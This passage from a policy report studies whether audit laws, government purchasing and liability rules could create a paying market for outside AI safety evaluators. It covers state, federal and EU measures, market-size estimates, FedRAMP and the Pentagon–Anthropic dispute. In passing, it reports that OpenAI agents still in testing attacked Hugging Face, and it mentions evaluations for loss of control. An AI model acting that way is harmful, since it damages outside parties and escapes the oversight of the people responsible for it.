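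| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers that signed the code | Model evaluation | For each model, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | For breaking the act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large developers | Compliance audit | Yearly | Independent auditor | Up to $1 million a day | Bill |
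| Federal FRONTIER Act | Very large developers | Risk assessment, as well as the audit | At least every six months | Licensed IVO | Up to $1 million a day | Bill |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Large developers | Compliance audit and model evaluation | Yearly, and at least every 120 days | Independent auditors and evaluators | Not final | In negotiation until January 5, 2027 |
| California Assure Act | Major AI companies | Auditors inside the company | Not final | Outside auditors | Not final | Bill, introduced in December |

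### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it measures and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's use of outside assessors, and the company's report on each new model must disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing. The law does not require companies to hire outside assessors, so a company that hired none can comply by saying so.

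An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and covered developers with $100 million in revenue. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the threshold in response to the bill's opponents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the result trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and lets government check it. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations and assessments.

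New York's RAISE Act, as amended, no longer requires audits and otherwise resembles SB 53. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), written after the amendments, calls the Illinois law the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement. That is true of laws for frontier developers, though New York City also has such a requirement for hiring software. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging, in the United States and abroad, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Laws of this kind may lead a developer to hire more compliance staff, but they don't require it to buy anything from a safety company.

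### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue and computing power thresholds as California. Developers that cross them must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first cross the thresholds. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, explains any departures and examines the internal controls meant to keep the developer to its commitments. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to state officials. DLA Piper notes that the law gives the state no explicit right to see what the developer removed.

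Lawyers disagree about how much the auditor must check. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of compliance with the act's obligations generally, which would include reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. DLA Piper reads the act as requiring an audit only of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, which would cost less. On either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, and the auditor need not test a model.

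A developer that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines alone are too small to support expensive work. Under the buyer's rule from the first section, a $2 million audit would not be worth buying just to avoid a first fine. However, a developer would probably lose more than the fine if it became known for skipping its safety audit.

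Late amendments also weakened the demand. Legislators moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the law creates no civil liability, according to the news outlet Capitol Wolf. An auditing startup founded to meet demand from SB 315 therefore needs other income until 2028.

It is also unclear whether startups will get the work. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* names METR, Transluce and Averi, all members of a coalition of small research organisations, as possible auditors. METR and Transluce already assess OpenAI without payment. If they did audits under SB 315 on the same terms, the law would not generate any revenue.

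### California sets rules for auditors but gives them no clients

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

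Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 obliges anyone to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly does not require a company to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or running an AI system (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 restricts who can sell audits, so it does not affect a company that has no other reason to buy one.

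The laws could still affect the market. State recognition would help customers tell competent auditors from bad ones. SB 813 covers ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models, so an IVO could sell its services to a bank or a hospital. Companies also have a modest legal reason to buy an audit, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider one done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

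Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she expects "more required or expected audits" to follow. The laws make that easier, because a later bill could require companies to use auditors the state already recognises. But a small auditor will have to pay for registration and documentation before it knows whether such a bill will pass.

### What the European code asks for

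The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the risks they find, but developers may do the testing themselves. The act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further by committing companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none.

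Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code was published. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, so the code probably adds some demand, though it is hard to tell how much because these companies were already using outside evaluators. The code also asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. That helps researchers, but it also gives developers outside testing that they don't have to pay for.

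### Proposals for stronger obligations

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It separates developers by size and would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as Illinois does. A large developer is one that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

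A very large developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to keep a licensed IVO working on a continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. "Adequate" means good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is far harder to judge than whether the company followed its own rules, and should require more expensive staff.

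IVOs would also have work to do after each report, which makes their role closer to ongoing supervision than to an annual audit. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the fixes are enough. If the IVO later learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have to report this within a week. The government could also order extra assessments at any time, for example after a serious incident.

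The penalty could reach $1 million for each day of a continuing violation, so going a whole year without an IVO could cost as much as

365 days × $1 million = $365 million

which is enough to make almost any plausible fee worth paying.

Several provisions would affect who could enter the business. IVOs would have near-complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, which matters to small firms that could never afford such damages. They could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. But they would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. Neither an auditor nor a developer could have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire, which Anthropic partly owns, could not do Anthropic's yearly audit. A startup that earns most of its income from selling monitoring software to developers might struggle to get an IVO licence.

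Massachusetts may act sooner. The state Senate's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, assess whether those models can speed up AI research, and say whether they disagree with the company's own risk report. A developer could divide the work among several firms, so a startup that tests only for cyberattack risks could win a contract.

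To prepare for a shortage of evaluators, the amendment also directs the state attorney general to write qualification standards, explore licensing and provide resources to new organisations. Developers could pay evaluators "reasonable market rates" only if the state had not set up another source of funding.

California's proposed Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies. METR's staff already work in roughly this way at Anthropic by invitation, and the bill would remove the company's choice. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). In an emergency, state officials could stop a company from training a model, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a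 summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

### The argument over compulsory audits

Supporters of the Massachusetts provision want someone other than the developer to judge how dangerous a model is. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared an Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He meant this as a criticism, but the risks people worry about in a frontier model are not the kind a routine inspection checks for.

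OpenAI also argues that frequent evaluations would delay models that could help defend computers against attack. Under the amendment, the timing of evaluations depends on the calendar and the developer's risk reports, not on releases, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. A release would therefore not have to wait for an evaluator's approval. Evaluations would still take time from some of the staff who prepare releases, which could cause a smaller delay.

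Opponents of compulsory audits have a stronger argument, which is that AI auditors lack shared standards. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules shared across their profession. Critics of the Illinois bill complained that it required auditing before any national standards or certification existed. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle but warns that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer might hire the more lenient one.

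Requiring audits may be what gets audit standards written, since few people will spend years writing rules for audits that nobody has to buy. The Illinois timetable leaves about 18 months between signature and the first audits to write these standards. A later section discusses whether the audits reduce risk and who should pay for them.

The last objection is that states will produce conflicting rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws for this reason. To limit the problem, SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements. That would save developers money, but auditors might sell one report instead of two.

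*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents a single national standard as one of the FRONTIER Act's main benefits. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. "New" might mean only obligations created after the bill, which would spare the existing Illinois law, or it might mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for state purchases.

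### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before then, the bill must be reintroduced. It has sponsors from both parties, so the change of control need not hurt its chances. President Trump would have to sign the new version, or Congress would have to override his veto. His administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, so he might favor a federal law that replaces them.

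A federal law could also reduce demand. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress overrode the Illinois law before the first audit and added no audit requirement of its own, auditors would lose the only American customers legally required to hire them, much as Tesla lost buyers for its credits.

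Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, it would take years to produce IVO revenue. If it became law in mid-2027, the government would have 180 days, until the end of that year, to write licensing rules. If the government licensed the first suitable IVO in mid-2028, very large developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one. The simpler yearly audits would be due from mid-2028.

Massachusetts is the closest to a decision. The provision is part of an economic development bill that the two chambers have been negotiating since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the House version has no rules for frontier AI and that the bill fails if the chambers don't agree by January 5. One of the lead negotiators was optimistic in early December, but another said that legislators might not finish all twelve bills in negotiation.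 The Senate amendment starts the obligation on January 1, 2027, so the negotiators may need a later date. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the industry as divided, so legislators are not facing a united lobby.

The Assure Act has only just been introduced. Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, but he leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign this one.

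### What would an audit cost?

None of the American measures sets a price. SB 813 and the Massachusetts amendment refer only to reasonable market rates, but there is no market yet to establish those rates. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the reported details of the Assure Act include no estimate of what it would cost companies.

Some of the best official cost estimates are forecasts that the European Commission made before anyone had done the work. In 2020 it expected audits under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to cost between about €55,000 and €545,000 each. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, it estimated that verifying an ordinary high-risk AI system would cost between €3,000 and €7,500. The second estimate was for products worth around €170,000, such as software for sorting job applications, so it is a poor guide to the cost of verifying a frontier model.

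Labour costs provide another estimate. At the invented rate used earlier, $1 million per person per year, six people would cost $500,000 for one month or $2 million for four months. The largest American companies pay their financial auditors from several million to tens of millions of dollars a year, which could serve as an upper limit because those auditors examine businesses operating in dozens of countries.

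### How large is the market?

The yearly market is

number of covered developers × audits or evaluations per year × price of each

Every input below is an assumption. The low case assumes the Illinois law covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The high case assumes 12, because companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba may also have trained models above the threshold. The counts for Europe and Massachusetts are the same. The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold, so the low case assumes eight large developers, four of them very large, and the high case assumes 20, eight of them very large.

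In the low case, a compliance audit costs $300,000, which is near the middle of the Commission's range for platform audits. In the high case it costs $3 million, enough to pay nine people for four months. A model evaluation costs $500,000 in the low case and $2 million in the high case, as in the staffing examples. An IVO's six-monthly report costs $2 million with four full-time staff in the low case, and $10 million with 20 in the high case.

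| Source of demand | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits (law, from 2028) | 5 × 1 × $0.3 million = $1.5 million | 12 × 1 × $3 million = $36 million |
| EU code evaluations (in force) | 5 × 1 × $0.5 million = $2.5 million | 12 × 3 × $2 million = $72 million |
| Massachusetts evaluations (bill) | 5 × 3 × $0.5 million = $7.5 million | 12 × 3 × $2 million = $72 million |
| FRONTIER Act audits (bill) | 8 × 1 × $0.3 million = $2.4 million | 20 × 1 × $3 million = $60 million |
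| FRONTIER Act IVO reports (bill) | 4 × 2 × $2 million = $16 million | 8 × 2 × $10 million = $160 million |

The measures already enacted would support between $4 million and $108 million of work a year once the Illinois audits begin. If Massachusetts also passed its provision, the range would be about $12 million to $180 million, assuming one compliance audit satisfied both states. If the FRONTIER Act passed and replaced the state laws, the range would be about $21 million to $292 million, including the European evaluations.

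The Assure Act is too vague to include in the table, but we can make a rough estimate based on METR's team at Anthropic. At the same labour rate of $1 million per auditor per year, six auditors working all year in each of twelve companies would cost $72 million.

These ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows the price. The high case multiplies the high assumptions together, so it is less likely than any one of them. It assumes that developers pay for separate evaluations in Europe and Massachusetts, though one report might satisfy both. It also counts work that developers would have bought anyway, which is not policy-created demand. The low case could also be too high, because nonprofits might do some of the work for free.

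Developers could easily afford more outside safety work. The highest total, $292 million, is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The market's size depends on what the law requires and how many companies it covers, not on what they can pay.

### What happened under two older audit laws

The EU's Digital Services Act has about as few customers as the frontier AI laws. Since 2023 it has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. About 25 services are in this group. At the Commission's forecast prices, their audits would be worth between

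25 × €55,000 ≈ €1.4 million and 25 × €545,000 ≈ €13.6 million

a year in total. The true figure may well be higher, since the auditors had to check dozens of obligations at companies as large as Google and Meta.

The platforms complied, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Most of the large platforms had hired big accounting firms such as EY, KPMG and Deloitte. These firms already had staff in every European country, procedures for managing conflicts of interest and names that regulators recognised. A few platforms hired other auditors. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a startup, audited Wikipedia.

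Large accounting firms could do well under the AI laws for the same reasons. The FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts amendment require compliance auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists or paying a small research group to help. The specialists would be in a stronger position on model evaluations, where knowing how to test a model matters more than knowing how to audit a company.

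European law also bars a platform from choosing an auditor that has sold it other related services in the previous twelve months. If AI laws copied this rule, a startup could not use an audit to sell the same developer its monitoring software, which would remove one of the more plausible ways for a small consultancy to become a large software business.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a law can create many potential customers for auditors but few published audits when enforcement is weak. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates have needed an independent audit for race and sex bias that is no more than a year old, and have had to publish a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits.

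The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Some may have had an audit, disliked the results and either stopped using the tool or withheld the results. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

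The city also did little to check whether companies were complying. In a 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while state auditors found 17 at the same companies.

The law allows fines of up to $1,500 for each day of a repeated violation, or about $550,000 over a year. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer without one has a 1% chance of being caught. Both numbers are invented. The expected fine is then

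0.01 × $1,500 × 365 ≈ $5,500

so an employer that cared only about the fine would not buy the audit.

A frontier developer could not skip an audit so easily, because the missing report would be obvious. There are only a few such developers, journalists and regulators know who they are, and the Illinois law requires each to file a disclosure statement with the state. Enforcement problems are more likely to involve a company that disputes whether its model crossed the computing threshold, or a foreign developer that releases models in Illinois without an office there.

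### Could this market support venture-backed companies?

On the figures used earlier, each of a venture fund's big successes needs about $130 million a year in profit. Suppose auditors keep 20% of their revenue as profit. Then even the highest total in the estimate would produce

$292 million × 0.2 ≈ $58 million

for all the auditors and evaluators together, less than half of what one successful company would need. Under the laws already enacted, the high case gives about $22 million.

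The market for legally required outside safety work therefore looks suited to specialist firms. A firm with 30 people and $20 million in revenue could do useful work and earn its owners a good living, but its returns would disappoint venture investors. Some investors may pay a higher price relative to profit because they expect growth. Goodfire's investors probably did, but they were betting on its technology rather than on fees from compulsory audits.

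A firm with a 20% margin needs $650 million in revenue to make $130 million in profit. If its only customers were twelve developers, each would have to pay it $54 million a year, which is more than most large companies pay for their financial audits. Otherwise, it would need about 6,500 customers paying $100,000 each. That many businesses use AI for consequential work, but no law on catastrophic risk covers them, and most could not cause a catastrophe.

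A startup could sell software to the auditors instead of competing with them. If IVOs needed tools to run thousands of tests on each new model or to search records of what AI agents had done, one company could supply all of them without its own licence. The FRONTIER Act's rules on subcontracting would also let it carry out part of an assessment. This approach would raise the startup's margin but not the total that developers spend, so the startup would still need other customers.

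Legislators could widen the market by covering ordinary harms. The Massachusetts amendment asks the attorney general to study licensing evaluators for non-catastrophic risks, such as personal injury and property damage. If hospitals, banks and employers then needed evaluations, evaluators would have thousands of buyers but would spend most of their time on problems unrelated to catastrophic risk. New York City's experience suggests that the law would also need an agency that checks compliance and clear rules on who is covered. Insurers or public agencies might also create demand without a new mandate if they began to ask for an IVO's report.

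Covering more frontier developers would add less. SB 53's original threshold of $100 million in revenue might have brought in a few more companies, but training a model with more than 10^26 operations is so expensive that few smaller firms do it. More companies could cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, however, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them, to keep the law limited to developers whose models pose a catastrophic risk. If they raised the thresholds regularly, an auditor could still have only a handful of clients after ten years.

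## Can government purchasing create customers for AI safety?

Governments already spend money on AI, so they can create demand for safety work without passing an audit law. They can buy the work themselves or refuse to buy AI systems that come without evidence of safety, which leaves vendors to pay for the safety work. European, British and American agencies have started hiring researchers, but the sums are small. No current US federal purchasing rule requires vendors to provide broad evidence on catastrophic risk.

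### Contracts for safety work

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has hired outside specialists through a tender worth €9.08 million. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists five risks the tender covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and broader harms to society. For each risk, contractors hold workshops on how a disaster might happen, propose thresholds for concern and develop tests.

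A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, won the CBRN contract. Its members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which describes the contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio had received an earlier award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the broader social harms (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

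The tender's six lots average about €1.5 million each. If six organisations shared an average lot equally, each would get about €250,000. At the invented rate of $1 million per person per year used earlier, the whole tender would pay about ten people for one year.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice named after the law, specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. This secrecy makes sense because a developer that had seen a test could train its model to pass it. But a startup usually grows by selling the same product many times, and it may be able to sell a private test only once.

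Britain paid Mila, a research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Stotles' *International Resource*, a record of the contract. The official notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), describes the job as finding and recruiting the report's experts. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers through grants. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, began in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities, and offered up to £1 million per project.

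American spending could grow the most. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. A June 2026 House draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would give CAISI $100 million a year. But Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that CAISI would also have to use that money to write standards and oversee private auditors. Only part of it would therefore reach outside firms.

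SecureBio's two awards suggest that a specialist can find more than one government buyer. But most of the recipients are nonprofits, and the sums are far below what venture investors need. By the previous section's figures, a big success needs about $650 million in yearly revenue. Even if CAISI spent the whole $100 million on one company, it would provide less than a sixth of that.

### How cloud security became a condition of sale

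Purchasing conditions can draw on vendors' money as well as the government's. The US government has used one for cloud computing since 2011, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A company that wants to store or process federal agencies' data on its cloud service generally has to go through these steps:

1. The company documents how it meets a list of security requirements. There are more than 300 for moderately sensitive data and more than 400 for the most sensitive unclassified data.
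2. It usually pays an accredited private assessor to test them.
3. Government officials review the results and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.
4. The company keeps scanning for flaws and pays for a new assessment every year.

The assessors therefore have customers who come back each year because the government requires it.

The process has been expensive and slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Authorisation often took a year or more, and by 2023 the programme had approved only about 300 services. In 2025 the government began replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks.

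Agencies also ignored the rule when it was inconvenient. In a 2019 review by the same office, 15 of 24 agencies admitted they didn't always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 unauthorised cloud services.

A vendor will pay for certification only if its expected profit from government sales covers the cost. Suppose certification costs $2 million and vendors keep 20% of their revenue as profit. A vendor expecting $200 million in government sales would earn $40 million and pay for certification, but a startup expecting $5 million in sales would earn only $1 million and stay out. A certification requirement can therefore protect large vendors from smaller competitors, including small AI safety companies that want to sell their own software to the government.

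Anthropic's model Claude received FedRAMP authorisation at the highest level in June 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The company also went through 18 months of vetting for a security clearance. A month after the FedRAMP approval, the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. FedRAMP checks whether a service protects the government's data, not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

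When FedRAMP began in 2011, its assessors could check against a catalogue of security requirements that the government had published in 2005. A similar scheme for catastrophic risk would lack this advantage.

Private assessors might not get the work anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI proposal, points out that FedRAMP relies on them because there are too many cloud services for the government to assess itself. There are only about five leading AI developers, so Khan suggests that government staff could assess them directly. This might be quicker to set up, and assessors would not be paid by the companies they assess. It would also leave private evaluators without those customers, unless the government hired them to help. Khan acknowledges that the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally,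 and says a mix of public and private assessors would then be reasonable.

### What federal buyers ask for now

| Rule or proposal | Evidence required | Does it cover catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Assessment of a cloud service's security | Only indirectly, by making hacking harder |
| Rules for civilian agencies, April 2025 | Tests of uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety | Only as far as it arises from the agency's own use |
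| Executive order, June 2, 2026 | None required; developers can volunteer for tests of hacking ability | Cyberattacks only |
| National security memorandum, June 5, 2026 | Tests of security, reliability and control | Partly |
| OpenAI's proposal | A recognised safety evaluation | Probably, though it doesn't define the evaluation |

The rules for civilian agencies cover how an agency uses an AI system. For example, an agency using AI to help decide who receives benefits has to test the system and monitor it for errors. Whether the same model could design a pathogen is irrelevant to that decision, so the agency has no reason to ask.

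The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order doesn't make this access a condition of any purchase, and it rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

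The order could still influence purchasing informally. *Executive Order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage when competing for government AI contracts. But the government does the testing, so a developer could take part without hiring an outside evaluator. The order offers more to cybersecurity firms, because it expands federal use of AI tools for defending computers and directs officials to look for grant money for tools that find software flaws.

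Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set policy for the AI that military and intelligence agencies buy. These systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor and correct them. A company that monitors AI agents could sell its service to agencies or their suppliers as a way to meet this requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

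The memorandum also tells agencies to adopt the newest models quickly and ensure that no vendor can disable a system or significantly change it without the government's approval. Control here mainly means keeping AI available and obedient to its users. Some of the same tests would help detect a system that was escaping human control, but a system that follows orders perfectly can still help its user cause a catastrophe.

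### OpenAI's proposed condition

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the executive order, goes further. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier AI systems that have not had a "recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies also couldn't buy products that rely on an unevaluated model. OpenAI doesn't specify what the evaluation would cover, but the wider proposal focuses on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development.

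OpenAI separately wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unevaluated. The purchasing condition might matter most in that case, because agencies still couldn't use the model, which would give the developer a reason to get the evaluation done.

Khan considers the condition one of the more enforceable parts of the proposal, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority. Her main objection is that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress at improving itself, so an agency can't yet tell a vendor what to submit. She also worries that the condition could in effect limit the government to buying from a few established companies.

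The second concern affects how many customers the condition would create. Suppose a small software company sells agencies a product built on a free model that nobody has evaluated. It could pay $2 million for an evaluation, but switching to a model that OpenAI has already had evaluated would usually be cheaper. One evaluation can also serve every vendor that uses the model in a similar way, although more evaluations would be needed if they covered the whole system, including its safeguards, as OpenAI wants. The condition might therefore bring evaluators a few large customers, while many small vendors become customers of OpenAI instead.

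### When the government wants fewer restrictions

A powerful buyer can also press a company to loosen its safeguards, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

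In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, ending the two-year agreement after about eight months.

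The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority was concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

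Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to accept its restrictions. The San Francisco court found that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors, so it could still pick one that imposes no limits. In the buyer's rule, a restriction that loses a vendor its contract has a negative private benefit.

However, the dispute was about how the customer could use the model, not whether anyone had tested it. The Pentagon might reject a vendor's restrictions and still pay for evidence that a model won't fail during an operation. Evaluators could sell that evidence, but they would mostly test for the failures that worry the military.

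### How much leverage does the government have?

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, so an agreement of that size would now bring in

$100 million ÷ $67,000 million ≈ 0.15%

of its revenue. At a 20% margin, it would earn $20 million a year in profit. That is enough to justify a $2 million evaluation. It wouldn't justify a delay that cost the company 1% of one quarter's revenue, since a fifth of that $168 million is about $34 million. Government contracts of this size can pay for evidence, but they can't pay a large developer to slow down.

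Other agencies and defence contractors also buy AI, so the government's total influence is larger than one agreement suggests. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions in lost business. But much of that pressure came from cutting the company off from other customers, and the San Francisco court found that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. An ordinary purchasing condition covers only what a vendor sells to the government, directly or through a contractor.

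Developers can also make a separate product for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave their commercial models unchanged. Purchasing conditions are even harder to apply to models that a developer uses only internally, because nobody buys them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a condition on finished products wouldn't have applied to them.

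A new administration can change purchasing policy without asking Congress. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden directed the institute that became CAISI to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. President Trump replaced the memorandum with his own in June 2026. An evaluator that had hired staff to meet demand from Biden's memorandum could have lost its customers within two years.

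FedRAMP has lasted much longer, through changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025. Agencies and vendors had built their purchasing around it by the time Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The programme was then eleven years old, which is longer than most venture funds can wait.

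## Can liability and insurance make safety worth buying?

A company may also pay for safety because it fears lawsuits. Liability can lead to a sale in four steps:

1. A law or court ruling makes an AI company responsible for some kind of harm, which raises the damages it expects to pay.
2. The company buys insurance against those damages.
3. The insurer estimates how likely a claim is and sets the premium, which is the yearly price of the cover.
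4. If a safety product makes a claim less likely, the insurer charges less to companies that use it, or refuses to cover those that don't.

Suppose a company that sells AI agents to hospitals has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss for which it would be liable. Monitoring software that costs $300,000 a year would halve that chance. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If this insurer aims for half, it charges

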